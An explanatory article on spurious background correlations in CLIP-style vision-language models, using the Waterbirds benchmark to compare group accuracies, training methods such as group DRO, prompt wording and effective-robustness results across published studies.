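# Spurious background correlations in CLIP and similar vision-language models

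## What a spurious background correlation is and how it is measured

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model, a type of model that handles images and text together. It learns from images and their captions on the internet, and can then sort new images into any categories a user describes in words. Like earlier image classifiers, vision-language models can use an object's surroundings as evidence of what the object is, which leads to mistakes when the object appears somewhere unusual.

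A classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds might be shown a picture of a gull in front of a bamboo forest. The gull has the bill and plumage of a waterbird, but the forest is evidence for a landbird, because most birds in front of trees are landbirds. If the classifier gives the forest more weight than the bird, it labels the gull a landbird.

The link between forests and landbirds is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between a class and a feature that does not define the class. Such a link can fail in new data. The shape of the bill is a *core feature*, which is part of the object itself. Spurious correlations are common in ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most images labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labelled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer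 Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*).

Deciding which features are spurious takes some human judgement. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, search for candidates by subtracting a model's accuracy on images without an attribute from its accuracy on images with it. They found that a CLIP model used the presence of a baby to recognize a baby's pacifier. But a large gap can also appear for an attribute that is arguably part of the class, as when a model does worse on taxis that are not yellow. They therefore leave the decision to a person who knows the domain. Backgrounds in bird photos are easier to judge, because the background does not change which species the bird is.

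Evidence that classifiers rely on backgrounds predates CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) traces the point to 2016 work by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. Kirichenko and colleagues cite Beery and colleagues (2018), among others, for the loss of accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds (the usual example is a cow on a beach). They also describe networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. When they retrained only the final layer of large ImageNet models, the models relied less on background and texture, which means they had relied on them to some extent before. The size of the effect is hard to measure in natural photographs, because a cow on a beach may also be further from the camera than a cow in a meadow, or half hidden by a boat. For a cleaner measurement,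 an experimenter must decide which animal goes with which scene.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues built such a dataset in 2019 and named it Waterbirds. They began with CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, each with a mask marking the bird's pixels. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards, grebes and mergansers) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then used the masks to cut out each bird and paste it onto a scene from Places, a collection of pictures of locations. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests.

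A *group* is the set of all examples that share one class and one background, so Waterbirds has four. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on training without group labels, lists their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

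In the Waterbirds training split, 95% of the birds in each class have a *matching background*, the one that usually accompanies the class, and 5% have a *conflicting background*. *Just Train Twice* (2021) and most of the later literature call landbirds on water and waterbirds on land the two *minority groups*. The split has more than three landbirds on water for every waterbird on land because the dataset has far more landbirds.

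In the test split, by contrast, half of each class appears on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. If the test split had kept the 95-to-5 proportions, it would have held about 64 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on 64 images has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With the 642 waterbirds on land that it actually contains, the standard error is about 2 points. The classes themselves are still unbalanced, with landbirds making up 78% of the test images.

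### Worst-group accuracy and the adjusted average

For each group, take the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. The lowest of the four shares is the *worst-group accuracy*:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups, $n_g$ is the number of test images in group $g$, $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class. The bracketed term is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, use the highest error rate in any group, which is one minus this quantity.

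The average accuracy on Waterbirds needs a little care, because the test split has a different mix of groups from the training split. The 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues computes the accuracy in each test group and then weights it by that group's share of the training split. The result is the *adjusted average accuracy*:

$$\text{adjusted average} = \sum_{g}\frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\,\text{accuracy}_g$$

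The adjusted average estimates the classifier's accuracy on new data with the same skew as its training data. Errors in the smallest group barely affect it. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training split, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the adjusted average by less than half a point. The same errors would lower a plain average over the test images by 4.4 points.

Worst-group accuracy does not show why a classifier fails. A classifier that answers "landbird" to every image scores 0% on waterbirds on land, even though it ignores the background. A general leaning towards one label, whatever the background, is a *class offset*. Comparing the two groups of the same class distinguishes it from a background effect. The classifier that always answers "landbird" also scores 0% on waterbirds on water, whereas one misled by forests would do well there.

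### Why ordinary training fails on the rare group

Most supervised classifiers come out of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the ordinary kind of training that minimizes the average loss over all examples. The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label, and training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

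where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. On Waterbirds, a rule that ignores the bird and reads the label off the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right. That leaves 240 exceptions. A large network can memorize them, which means fitting them through accidental details of those particular images. The average loss is then close to zero, and the network has learned little that would help with a new waterbird in front of a new forest.

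This account has a gap in it. The bird predicts the label too, and does so in all four groups, so why would training settle on the background? The 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues proposes that training favours whichever solution requires the model to memorize the fewest examples. A model that relies on the background has to memorize the minority groups. A model that relies on the bird has to memorize every image, in any group, whose bird it finds hard to read. With the Waterbirds proportions, the background is the cheaper choice once the bird features alone would misjudge more than about 5% of the training images. (That is a rough calculation, since real networks use both kinds of feature at once.)

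They tested the idea on artificial data in which they could set the proportions. In 90% of the 3,000 training examples, a spurious feature agreed with the label, and the core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit every training example. Very large models fitted them all, and their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers balanced the groups, or replaced the spurious features with noise, the large models no longer had this higher error.

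The result has also been proved for a simplified linear version. In this version, each training example carries its own random noise, which a large model can use to memorize it. Memorizing an example requires extra weight on its noise, and training arrives at the classifier with the smallest weights that fits all the data. If a classifier uses only the spurious feature, the squared size of its weights need grow only with the number of minority examples. If it uses only the core feature, the squared size grows with the whole training set. When the minority is small enough, the spurious classifier therefore has smaller weights, so training favors it, and the worst-group error is at least two thirds. The theorem requires the minority groups to make up at most one example in 2,001, which is extreme compared with one in twenty for Waterbirds. It therefore shows that the mechanism can operate,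 but the evidence that it does so on bird photographs comes from the experiments.

On Waterbirds, the same study trained models with extra weight on the minority groups. Those large enough to reach zero training error had their highest test error on waterbirds on land, and the best of them had a worst-group error of 42.4%. A smaller model that could not fit all the training data reached 26.6%. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

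### Group DRO and what it fixed

The standard remedy before CLIP was to change what training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the average loss in the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

In this formula, $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of that step's group. It requires group labels for all training images, but not for test images.

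Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO in 2019 using ResNet-50, a widely used image network that they started from pretrained weights. The Waterbirds test results, in per cent, were:

| Training | ERM, adjusted average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, adjusted average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, run to convergence | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
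| Stopped after one pass over the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Best setting from a wider search | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Under standard training, the ERM network labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but mislabelled 40% of its worst test group. This is consistent with memorization. The paper describes group DRO as performing about the same as ERM under standard training. That is true on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces it also used, but on Waterbirds group DRO was already 17 points ahead.

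In the two middle rows, the network cannot fit all the training data. Under ERM it fits the rare group poorly, because errors on so few examples barely raise the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the loss of the worst group, which would then be the rare one. The paper concludes that group DRO works well only when fitting is restrained, for example by a strong penalty or early stopping. A simpler method achieves much of the gain, though. Sampling every group equally often during training, with no worst-case objective, reached 88.0% in the wider search.

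If the worst group, at 6.7% accuracy, was waterbirds on land, the adjusted average of 93.8% leaves room for at most about 23% errors among waterbirds on water. The same network therefore recognized at least three quarters of waterbirds on water but only about 7% of those on land. Waterbirds are under a quarter of the training split, so a general tendency to predict landbirds (a class offset) may have contributed to the low figure, but it could not produce such a gap between backgrounds on its own.

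ERM results on Waterbirds also vary from paper to paper. Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% for an ERM-trained ResNet-50, and *ExMap* reports 76.8%. When a paper reports a ten-point gain over ERM, it matters whether the same people trained both models.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the trained network on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on images with grey backgrounds from the start. They then trained a network on a version of the data with no conflicting backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the normal test images and 94% on those with grey backgrounds. So the networks had learned to recognize the birds, but the background was overriding what they had learned. They also report that a network's score for each class is roughly the sum of a score for the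 bird and a score for the background, which is consistent with this explanation.

I would be simpler if every removal experiment agreed.

*ExMap* ran a similar test, removing the backgrounds from the test images only, and its ERM network's mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2%, which is worse than random guessing. Differences in training may explain the conflict, or the network may have treated a blank background as evidence for one of the labels because it had never seen one. In either case, removing the background does not necessarily isolate how well a network recognizes the bird.

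### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP can classify the Waterbirds images without any training on them, so the explanation based on the 56 rare examples does not directly apply to it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover a wide range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

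CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder, which is either a ResNet or a newer design called a Vision Transformer, turns an image into a vector, or list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The text encoder does the same for a piece of text. CLIP maps both embeddings into one shared space and scales them to length 1, so their inner product equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

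*Contrastive pretraining* adjusts the two encoders so that true image-caption pairs score higher than mismatched ones. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are true pairs. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the embedding of its caption. In the two-term form that Yang and colleagues use, the loss is

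$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i \cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i \cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j \cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $i$ among all the images. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a blind guess among 32,768 options adds about 10.4 to each term before averaging. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. The model learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and Radford and colleagues cap the factor that multiplies the similarities, $1/\tau$, at 100. At that limit, a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity changes the odds between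 two captions by a factor of about 2.7.

The loss formula has no separate term for the object. Any feature of an image that helps the model distinguish its caption from the other 32,767 in the batch lowers the loss, whether that feature is a bird or the sea behind it.

*Zero-shot classification* reuses this matching ability to assign an image to the class whose text prompt has the most similar embedding, with no training on the task. For Waterbirds one might write the prompts "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The text encoder embeds both prompts, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the closer prompt gives the answer. With $u$ for the image and $v_{\text{water}}$ and $v_{\text{land}}$ for the prompts, the answer is "waterbird" whenever

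$$u \cdot (v_{\text{water}} - v_{\text{land}}) > 0$$

The temperature does not affect the decision, which depends only on where the image embedding falls along a single direction in the embedding space. If a forest background shifts the embedding towards the landbird end of that direction, a waterbird's features must shift it back far enough for the image to be classified correctly. Radford and colleagues note that this linear classifier has no bias term, the adjustable constant that supervised training would use to correct a general tendency to favour one class. Any such tendency caused by the prompts therefore remains.

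The wording of the prompts also affects accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine), and the captions CLIP was trained on are rarely a single word. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the label alone, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. A Waterbirds score for CLIP therefore applies only to the encoder and prompts used to obtain it.

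None of these steps uses the Waterbirds training split, and the 400 million pairs have no labels for bird and background. CLIP often does worst on waterbirds on land too, but this cannot be because the Waterbirds training split has few such images.

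## Which Waterbirds group pretrained CLIP gets wrong, and why

Yang and colleagues tested two CLIP models on Waterbirds. One does worst on waterbirds on land, the other on landbirds on water.

Both models are OpenAI's own releases, and the researchers used them zero-shot with OpenAI's prompt templates. The smaller model has a ResNet-50 image encoder. The larger one, ViT-L/14@336px, has a Vision Transformer that takes in images of 336 by 336 pixels. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

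| Group | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14@336px |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.44 | 99.29 |
| Landbirds on water | 44.92 | 90.20 |
| Waterbirds on land | 59.03 | 33.96 |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.59 | 55.61 |
| Adjusted average | 90.8 | 88.5 |

Sampling error cannot explain the switch, because the two conflicting groups differ by 14 points in one model and 56 in the other, while their standard errors are at most about two points.

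The ResNet-50 behaves roughly as expected of a model that relies on backgrounds, with high accuracy when the background matches the bird and near-chance accuracy when it conflicts. The ViT, however, correctly classifies only 55.61% of waterbirds on water, even though the background favours the correct answer. Something other than the background must be biasing it towards "landbird".

### What the adjusted average leaves out

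Neither problem is visible in the adjusted averages. For the ViT, weighting each group by its share of the training split gives

$$0.7295 \times 99.29 + 0.0384 \times 90.20 + 0.0117 \times 33.96 + 0.2204 \times 55.61 \approx 88.5$$

The third term is the worst group, waterbirds on land. The ViT mislabels 424 of the 642 in the test split, and those errors lower its adjusted average by 0.8 of a point. The adjusted average would be 88.2% if it got all 642 wrong and 89.3% if it got them all right. Waterbirds on water account for 9.8 of the 11.5 points between the ViT's adjusted average and 100%. For comparison, a classifier that labels every image "landbird" has an adjusted average of 76.8%.

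The ResNet-50's 90.8% average uses the same weights. Its worst group, landbirds on water, has a weight of 3.8%, so misclassifying more than half of those birds lowers the average by only 2.1 points.

The choice of average changes which model looks better. The ResNet-50 leads the ViT by about 2 points on the adjusted average and by 11 points on worst-group accuracy. But the ViT leads 83.7% to 70.5% on a plain average over the test images, where half the birds of each class have a conflicting background.

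### Bird, background and class offset

A short calculation using only the four accuracies above can separate the effect of the background from a general tendency to predict one label. Yang and colleagues did not report this calculation.

CLIP assigns each image a score, $u \cdot (v_{\text{land}} - v_{\text{water}})$, and classifies it as a landbird when the score is positive. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in all four groups, then the share of a group's images classified as landbirds determines how many standard deviations the group's mean score is from zero. This signed distance is $z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the normal quantile function. A share of 50% puts the mean at 0, 84% puts it at about +1, and 16% puts it at about −1. For waterbirds, the share classified as landbirds is the error rate.

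| Group | ResNet-50, "landbird" answers | $z$ | ViT, "landbird" answers | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.44% | 1.51 | 99.29% | 2.45 |
| Landbirds on water | 44.92% | −0.13 | 90.20% | 1.29 |
| Waterbirds on land | 40.97% | −0.23 | 66.04% | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds on water | 8.41% | −1.38 | 44.39% | −0.14 |

The second assumption is that the influences on the score add up:

$$z = m \pm B \pm K$$

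Here $m$ is the class offset, $B$ is the effect of the bird (added for a landbird, subtracted for a waterbird), and $K$ is the effect of the background (added for land, subtracted for water).

For the ViT, the average of the four quantiles is (2.45 + 1.29 + 0.41 − 0.14)/4 = 1.00, which is the offset. The landbird groups average 1.87 and the waterbird groups 0.14, and half the difference, 0.87, is the bird effect. The land groups average 1.43 and the water groups 0.58, so the background effect is 0.43. The same steps for the ResNet-50 complete the comparison:

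| Model | Bird effect | Background effect | Class offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | 0.87 | 0.43 | +1.00 |

The bird and the background affect the ResNet-50's prediction almost equally, so its accuracy is close to chance when they disagree. The ViT responds a little more to the bird and much less to the background than the ResNet-50 does, but its worst-group accuracy is lower because its bias towards "landbird" is larger than the effect of either the bird or the background. For a waterbird on land, this bias and the background both favour the wrong answer.

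Writing out the accuracy of the two conflicting groups on the same scale shows why the worst group can change from model to model:

$$\text{landbirds on water: } B - K + m \qquad\qquad \text{waterbirds on land: } B - K - m$$

Under these assumptions, a stronger background effect lowers the scores of both groups by the same amount, so it can make both bad but cannot make one worse than the other. The difference between the groups comes from the offset. A model whose offset favors "landbird" will tend to fail on waterbirds on land, and one whose offset favors "waterbird" will tend to fail on landbirds on water.

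Subtracting 1.00 from each of the ViT's quantiles estimates its accuracy without its offset. Accuracy on waterbirds on land would rise from 34% to about 72%, and the worst group would become landbirds on water, at about 61%. If the offset stayed but the background effect vanished, the ViT would still get only about 45% of waterbirds right, while the ResNet-50 would get between 75% and 80% of each class right.

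These estimates are approximate because three quantities cannot reproduce four accuracies exactly. The residual is 0.12 for the ResNet-50 and 0.15 for the ViT. In both models it shifts the conflicting groups slightly towards "waterbird", as if water backgrounds affected predictions for landbirds more than land backgrounds affected predictions for waterbirds. The estimate of 61% includes this residual. A strictly additive model would put both conflicting groups at about 67% once the offset was removed, so neither would be worse than the other.

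The claim that the ViT depends less on the background is safer, since the raw percentages also support it. Moving from a matching to a conflicting background lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by 49 points on landbirds and 33 on waterbirds. The ViT's accuracy falls by 9 and 22 points.

The term "offset" could mislead, because the calculation measures the leaning at the midpoint between the two kinds of scene, which may not be neutral. If forests were strong evidence for a landbird and lakes only weak evidence for a waterbird, the offset would include that imbalance. It would also include any tendency of the pasted birds themselves to look more like one class than the other. Wrong labels in the test split would distort all three terms. The calculation still shows that the ViT's low score on waterbirds on land is mostly a problem it also has with waterbirds on water.

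### Two meanings of "minority"

Because zero-shot CLIP makes no use of the Waterbirds training split, deleting its 56 waterbirds on land, or adding 5,000 more, would leave both columns of accuracies exactly as they are. (The adjusted average would change, because the split supplies its weights.)

The rarity of a group in the Waterbirds training split does matter a great deal to a classifier trained on that split. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested this with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on top of CLIP's frozen ViT-B/16 image encoder. The probe's worst-group accuracy was 61.6% when the training data included the usual 5% of images with conflicting backgrounds, and 24.5% when it included none. The same CLIP model's zero-shot worst-group accuracy is 51.3% in either case.

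Training on the skewed split can also lower CLIP's worst-group accuracy. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022), a linear probe on a ResNet-50 CLIP reduced worst-group accuracy from 36.6% zero-shot to 7.9%, while average accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.5%. Zaazou and Thomas's probe may have helped partly because they weighted the loss to compensate for the shortage of waterbirds, but the two papers also used different encoders.

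The two kinds of rarity do not coincide in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Men with blond hair are a minority group in its training split, and networks trained on that split do badly on them. Yang and colleagues found no such drop in CLIP's accuracy, so they left CelebA out of their results. Zhang and Ré's figures are consistent with this. Their ResNet-50 CLIP had a gap of only 8 points between its average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA when used zero-shot, but 83 points after they trained a linear probe on the dataset.

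For pretrained CLIP, a minority group is a combination of bird and scene that is rare in its web training data. The proportions in that data need not match those in Waterbirds, and the scenes differ too. People often photograph mallards on lawns and gulls in car parks, so the data could include many waterbirds on land but none in a bamboo forest. Photos of sparrows with only ocean behind them are probably rare too. OpenAI has not released CLIP's 400 million training pairs, so outsiders cannot count any of these combinations.

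OpenAI trained both of the models that Yang and colleagues tested on the same collection, so the counts are the same for both, whatever they are. The rarity of conflicting backgrounds on the web may well explain why both models do poorly on them, but it cannot by itself explain why the ResNet-50 does worst on landbirds on water while the ViT does worst on waterbirds on land. That difference has to come from what each model learned from the same data. One possible source is the text encoder, because OpenAI trained a separate one for each model.

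### Class names and prompt wording

Changing the prompt wording changes the direction $v_{\text{land}} - v_{\text{water}}$, so it can change the bird effect, the background effect and the offset together. An offset arises if bird photographs in general lie closer to one prompt than to the other.

The names "waterbird" and "landbird" are awkward for this purpose. Each contains the name of a background. Suppose the text encoder treated each name as the sum of its parts, with $t_{\text{water}}$, $t_{\text{land}}$ and $t_{\text{bird}}$ as the embeddings of the parts. The bird would then cancel out:

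$$(t_{\text{land}} + t_{\text{bird}}) - (t_{\text{water}} + t_{\text{bird}}) = t_{\text{land}} - t_{\text{water}}$$

What remained would detect land and water scenes. It could recognize birds only if CLIP associated gulls with water whatever the background, perhaps because web captions for pictures of gulls mention the sea.

Zaazou and Thomas offer some evidence that CLIP's text encoders work roughly like this. They took 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp", embedded a prompt containing both words, and compared it with the sum of the two single-word prompts' embeddings. For the ViT-B/16 CLIP, the average cosine similarity was 0.90. They describe this as close to Word2Vec, an older model that represents words without regard to context. Word2Vec scored 0.99, while BERT, a language model that takes context into account, scored 0.79.

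The 0.90 is weaker evidence of addition than it looks, because the two single-word prompts already had an average similarity of 0.61 to each other. At that similarity, an encoder that completely ignored one of the two words would score $\sqrt{(1+0.61)/2}$, which is also about 0.90. For the larger ViT-L/14, the measured value was 0.87, and ignoring a word would score 0.91. Word2Vec's single words had a similarity of only 0.03, so its 0.99 does indicate addition. The test also used separate words joined by a comma, and a compound such as "waterbird" might behave differently.

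The group accuracies are evidence against the extreme version. A pure scene detector would predict "landbird" about equally often for both kinds of bird on the same background, unless the birds themselves look like land or water. In both of Yang and colleagues' models, the type of bird affects the predictions more than the background does. The word "water" may still add to the background effect, but the predictions clearly depend partly on the birds.

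The class names are also uncommon. Someone who posts a picture of a mallard is likely to call it a mallard or a duck, so CLIP may have been trained on few captions that show what "waterbird" covers. This could produce an offset, but it does not predict the direction. "Landbird" is also uncommon, so if CLIP simply gave unfamiliar labels lower scores, it is not obvious that "landbird" would score higher than "waterbird".

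Published zero-shot worst-group accuracies differ even for the same encoder. For CLIP with a ResNet-50, Zhang and Ré report 36.6% and Yang and colleagues report 44.9%. Zhang and Ré give "photo of a [class name]" as their example of a prompt, whereas Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's templates. The prompts are the most likely explanation for the 8-point difference, although other details of the evaluations may also have differed.

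Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) changed the wording more thoroughly in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. They replaced the two class names with species names and averaged the embeddings within each class. Their waterbird list has 43 entries, including "Laysan Albatross", "Mallard" and "Horned Puffin". They also added a third label, "background", and changed how CLIP scores an image. They compared the embedding at each location, rather than a single embedding for the whole image, with the three labels. They then discarded the locations that best matched "background" and used the rest to choose between the two bird classes.

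With this procedure, OpenAI's CLIP was 70.1% accurate on waterbirds on land, still its worst group. It scored 88.3% on waterbirds on water, 90.5% on landbirds on water and 99.1% on landbirds on land. If every error is counted as a prediction of the other bird class, the same split as before gives a bird effect of 1.35, a background effect of 0.43 and an offset of +0.49.

The bird effect is much larger here than with the ViT-L/14@336px and the offset is half the size, but the background effect is the same to two decimal places. Species names should give CLIP more information about the bird, and they remove the word "water" from the waterbird label (although the landbird list includes "Northern Waterthrush" and "Seaside Sparrow"). The background still mattered about as much relative to the spread of the scores, which suggests that the word "water" in the class name is not the only source of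 the background effect. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because the scoring also changed and the encoder may have changed too. Ranasinghe and colleagues do not say which OpenAI encoder produced these figures, though they list ViT-B/16 for CLIP elsewhere in the paper.

They also ran the procedure on their own CLIP model, trained on only 12 million image-text pairs. It did worst on landbirds on water, at 38.8%, and reached 48.1% on waterbirds on land. Its background effect is 0.44, almost the same as the first model's, but its bird effect is only 0.27 and its offset is slightly negative, at −0.13. Both models used the same prompts, so the wording cannot explain why the worst group differs between them.

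Zaazou and Thomas went back to the plain class names, putting "landbird" and "waterbird" into 40 templates, such as "a photo of a {}" and "a bad photo of a {}", and averaging the embeddings for each class. Their CLIP model was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of web images and captions, instead of OpenAI's private data. Besides the 51.3% for CLIP, they report 50.9% for SigLIP 2, a newer Google model trained to judge each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking it against the rest of the batch.

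CLIP's worst group, at 51.3%, was almost certainly waterbirds on land, although the paper does not identify it. The paper gives the original model's zero-shot accuracy on the Waterbirds test split as 76% for landbirds and 68% for waterbirds. Half the landbirds in that split are on water. If those had been the worst group, accuracy on landbirds on land would have to be about 101% for the class to average 76%. Rounding could reduce this to 99.7%, which is possible but hard to believe. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, accuracy on waterbirds on water was about 85%. The same check cannot be done for SigLIP 2.

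| Source | Model | Class wording | Worst group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | OpenAI CLIP, ResNet-50 | OpenAI templates | Landbirds on water | 44.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14@336px | OpenAI templates | Waterbirds on land | 34.0% |
| Zhang and Ré | CLIP, ResNet-50 | Class names in a prompt | Not stated | 36.6% |
| Ranasinghe and colleagues | OpenAI CLIP | Species names, plus "background" | Waterbirds on land | 70.1% |
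| Ranasinghe and colleagues | Own CLIP, 12 million pairs | Species names, plus "background" | Landbirds on water | 38.8% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP, ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | Class names in 40 templates | Waterbirds on land (inferred) | 51.3% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | Class names in 40 templates | Not stated | 50.9% |

The drop from 70.1% to 51.3% can't be attributed to using "waterbird" instead of species names alone, because the training data and scoring methods also differ. One model was trained on OpenAI's data and the other on LAION-2B, and only Ranasinghe and colleagues scored the image location by location and discarded the parts that looked like background.

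The scoring may matter less than it first appears, because the same paper found that CLIP captures little information about where things are in an image. In one example, CLIP matched the label "bird" to every part of the picture. Changing the model, however, can shift accuracy by as much as the whole 19-point difference. With identical species names, accuracy for waterbirds on land was 70.1% with OpenAI's CLIP and 48.1% with the model trained on 12 million pairs, a drop of 22 points.

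Ranasinghe and colleagues say their results "vary substantially" with the choice of prompts, which suggests that they tried several sets, but they give figures for only one. A proper test of the class names would change only the words, keep the same encoder and scoring, and report accuracy for all four groups. Those accuracies would show whether better names make the background matter less or mainly shrink the offset.

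## The view that contrastive pretraining protects against background correlations

CLIP's trouble with conflicting backgrounds is surprising because Radford and colleagues had argued that zero-shot models should be less prone to this kind of error. A network trained on ImageNet can learn any pattern that predicts ImageNet's labels, including patterns that hold only in that dataset. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't train on those labels, so it has no opportunity to learn the patterns specific to ImageNet. It also has no opportunity to learn the skew in the Waterbirds training split, because it doesn't train on that split.

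A footnote in Radford and colleagues' paper limits the argument by noting that a zero-shot model can still exploit correlations that its pretraining data share with the test data. Gulls appear near the sea in web photographs generally, so CLIP could learn that link without seeing Waterbirds. The claim that contrastive pretraining protects CLIP from this correlation is stronger than the one they made, because the pretraining would have to weaken a correlation in its own training data.

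### Effective robustness

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" tested CLIP on seven datasets that show ImageNet's classes, or broader versions of them, in other kinds of images. ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. ObjectNet shows objects at random angles against random backgrounds, and the other two datasets contain video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet's validation images.

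A better classifier tends to do better on all of them, so a high score on sketches may only reflect high accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed measuring *effective robustness*, the accuracy a model has beyond what its ImageNet accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ is a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of these models lose about 12 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. A model with 76% on ImageNet should score about 64% on ImageNetV2. Zero-shot CLIP scores 70%, so its effective robustness is about 6 points. Any gain in accuracy on the shifted data, whatever its cause, counts as *relative robustness*.

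The table compares the best zero-shot CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained linear probe on the same encoder and with Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers of the time. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP | EfficientNet-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | 84.9 |
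| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | 47.6 |

CLIP is 12 points behind EfficientNet-L2 on ImageNet but ahead on three of the seven shifted datasets. Across all seven, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Some of the improvement has little to do with spurious correlations. On the video dataset Youtube-BB, an ImageNet classifier has to recognize a "person" by pooling its scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, whereas CLIP can use the word "person" directly.

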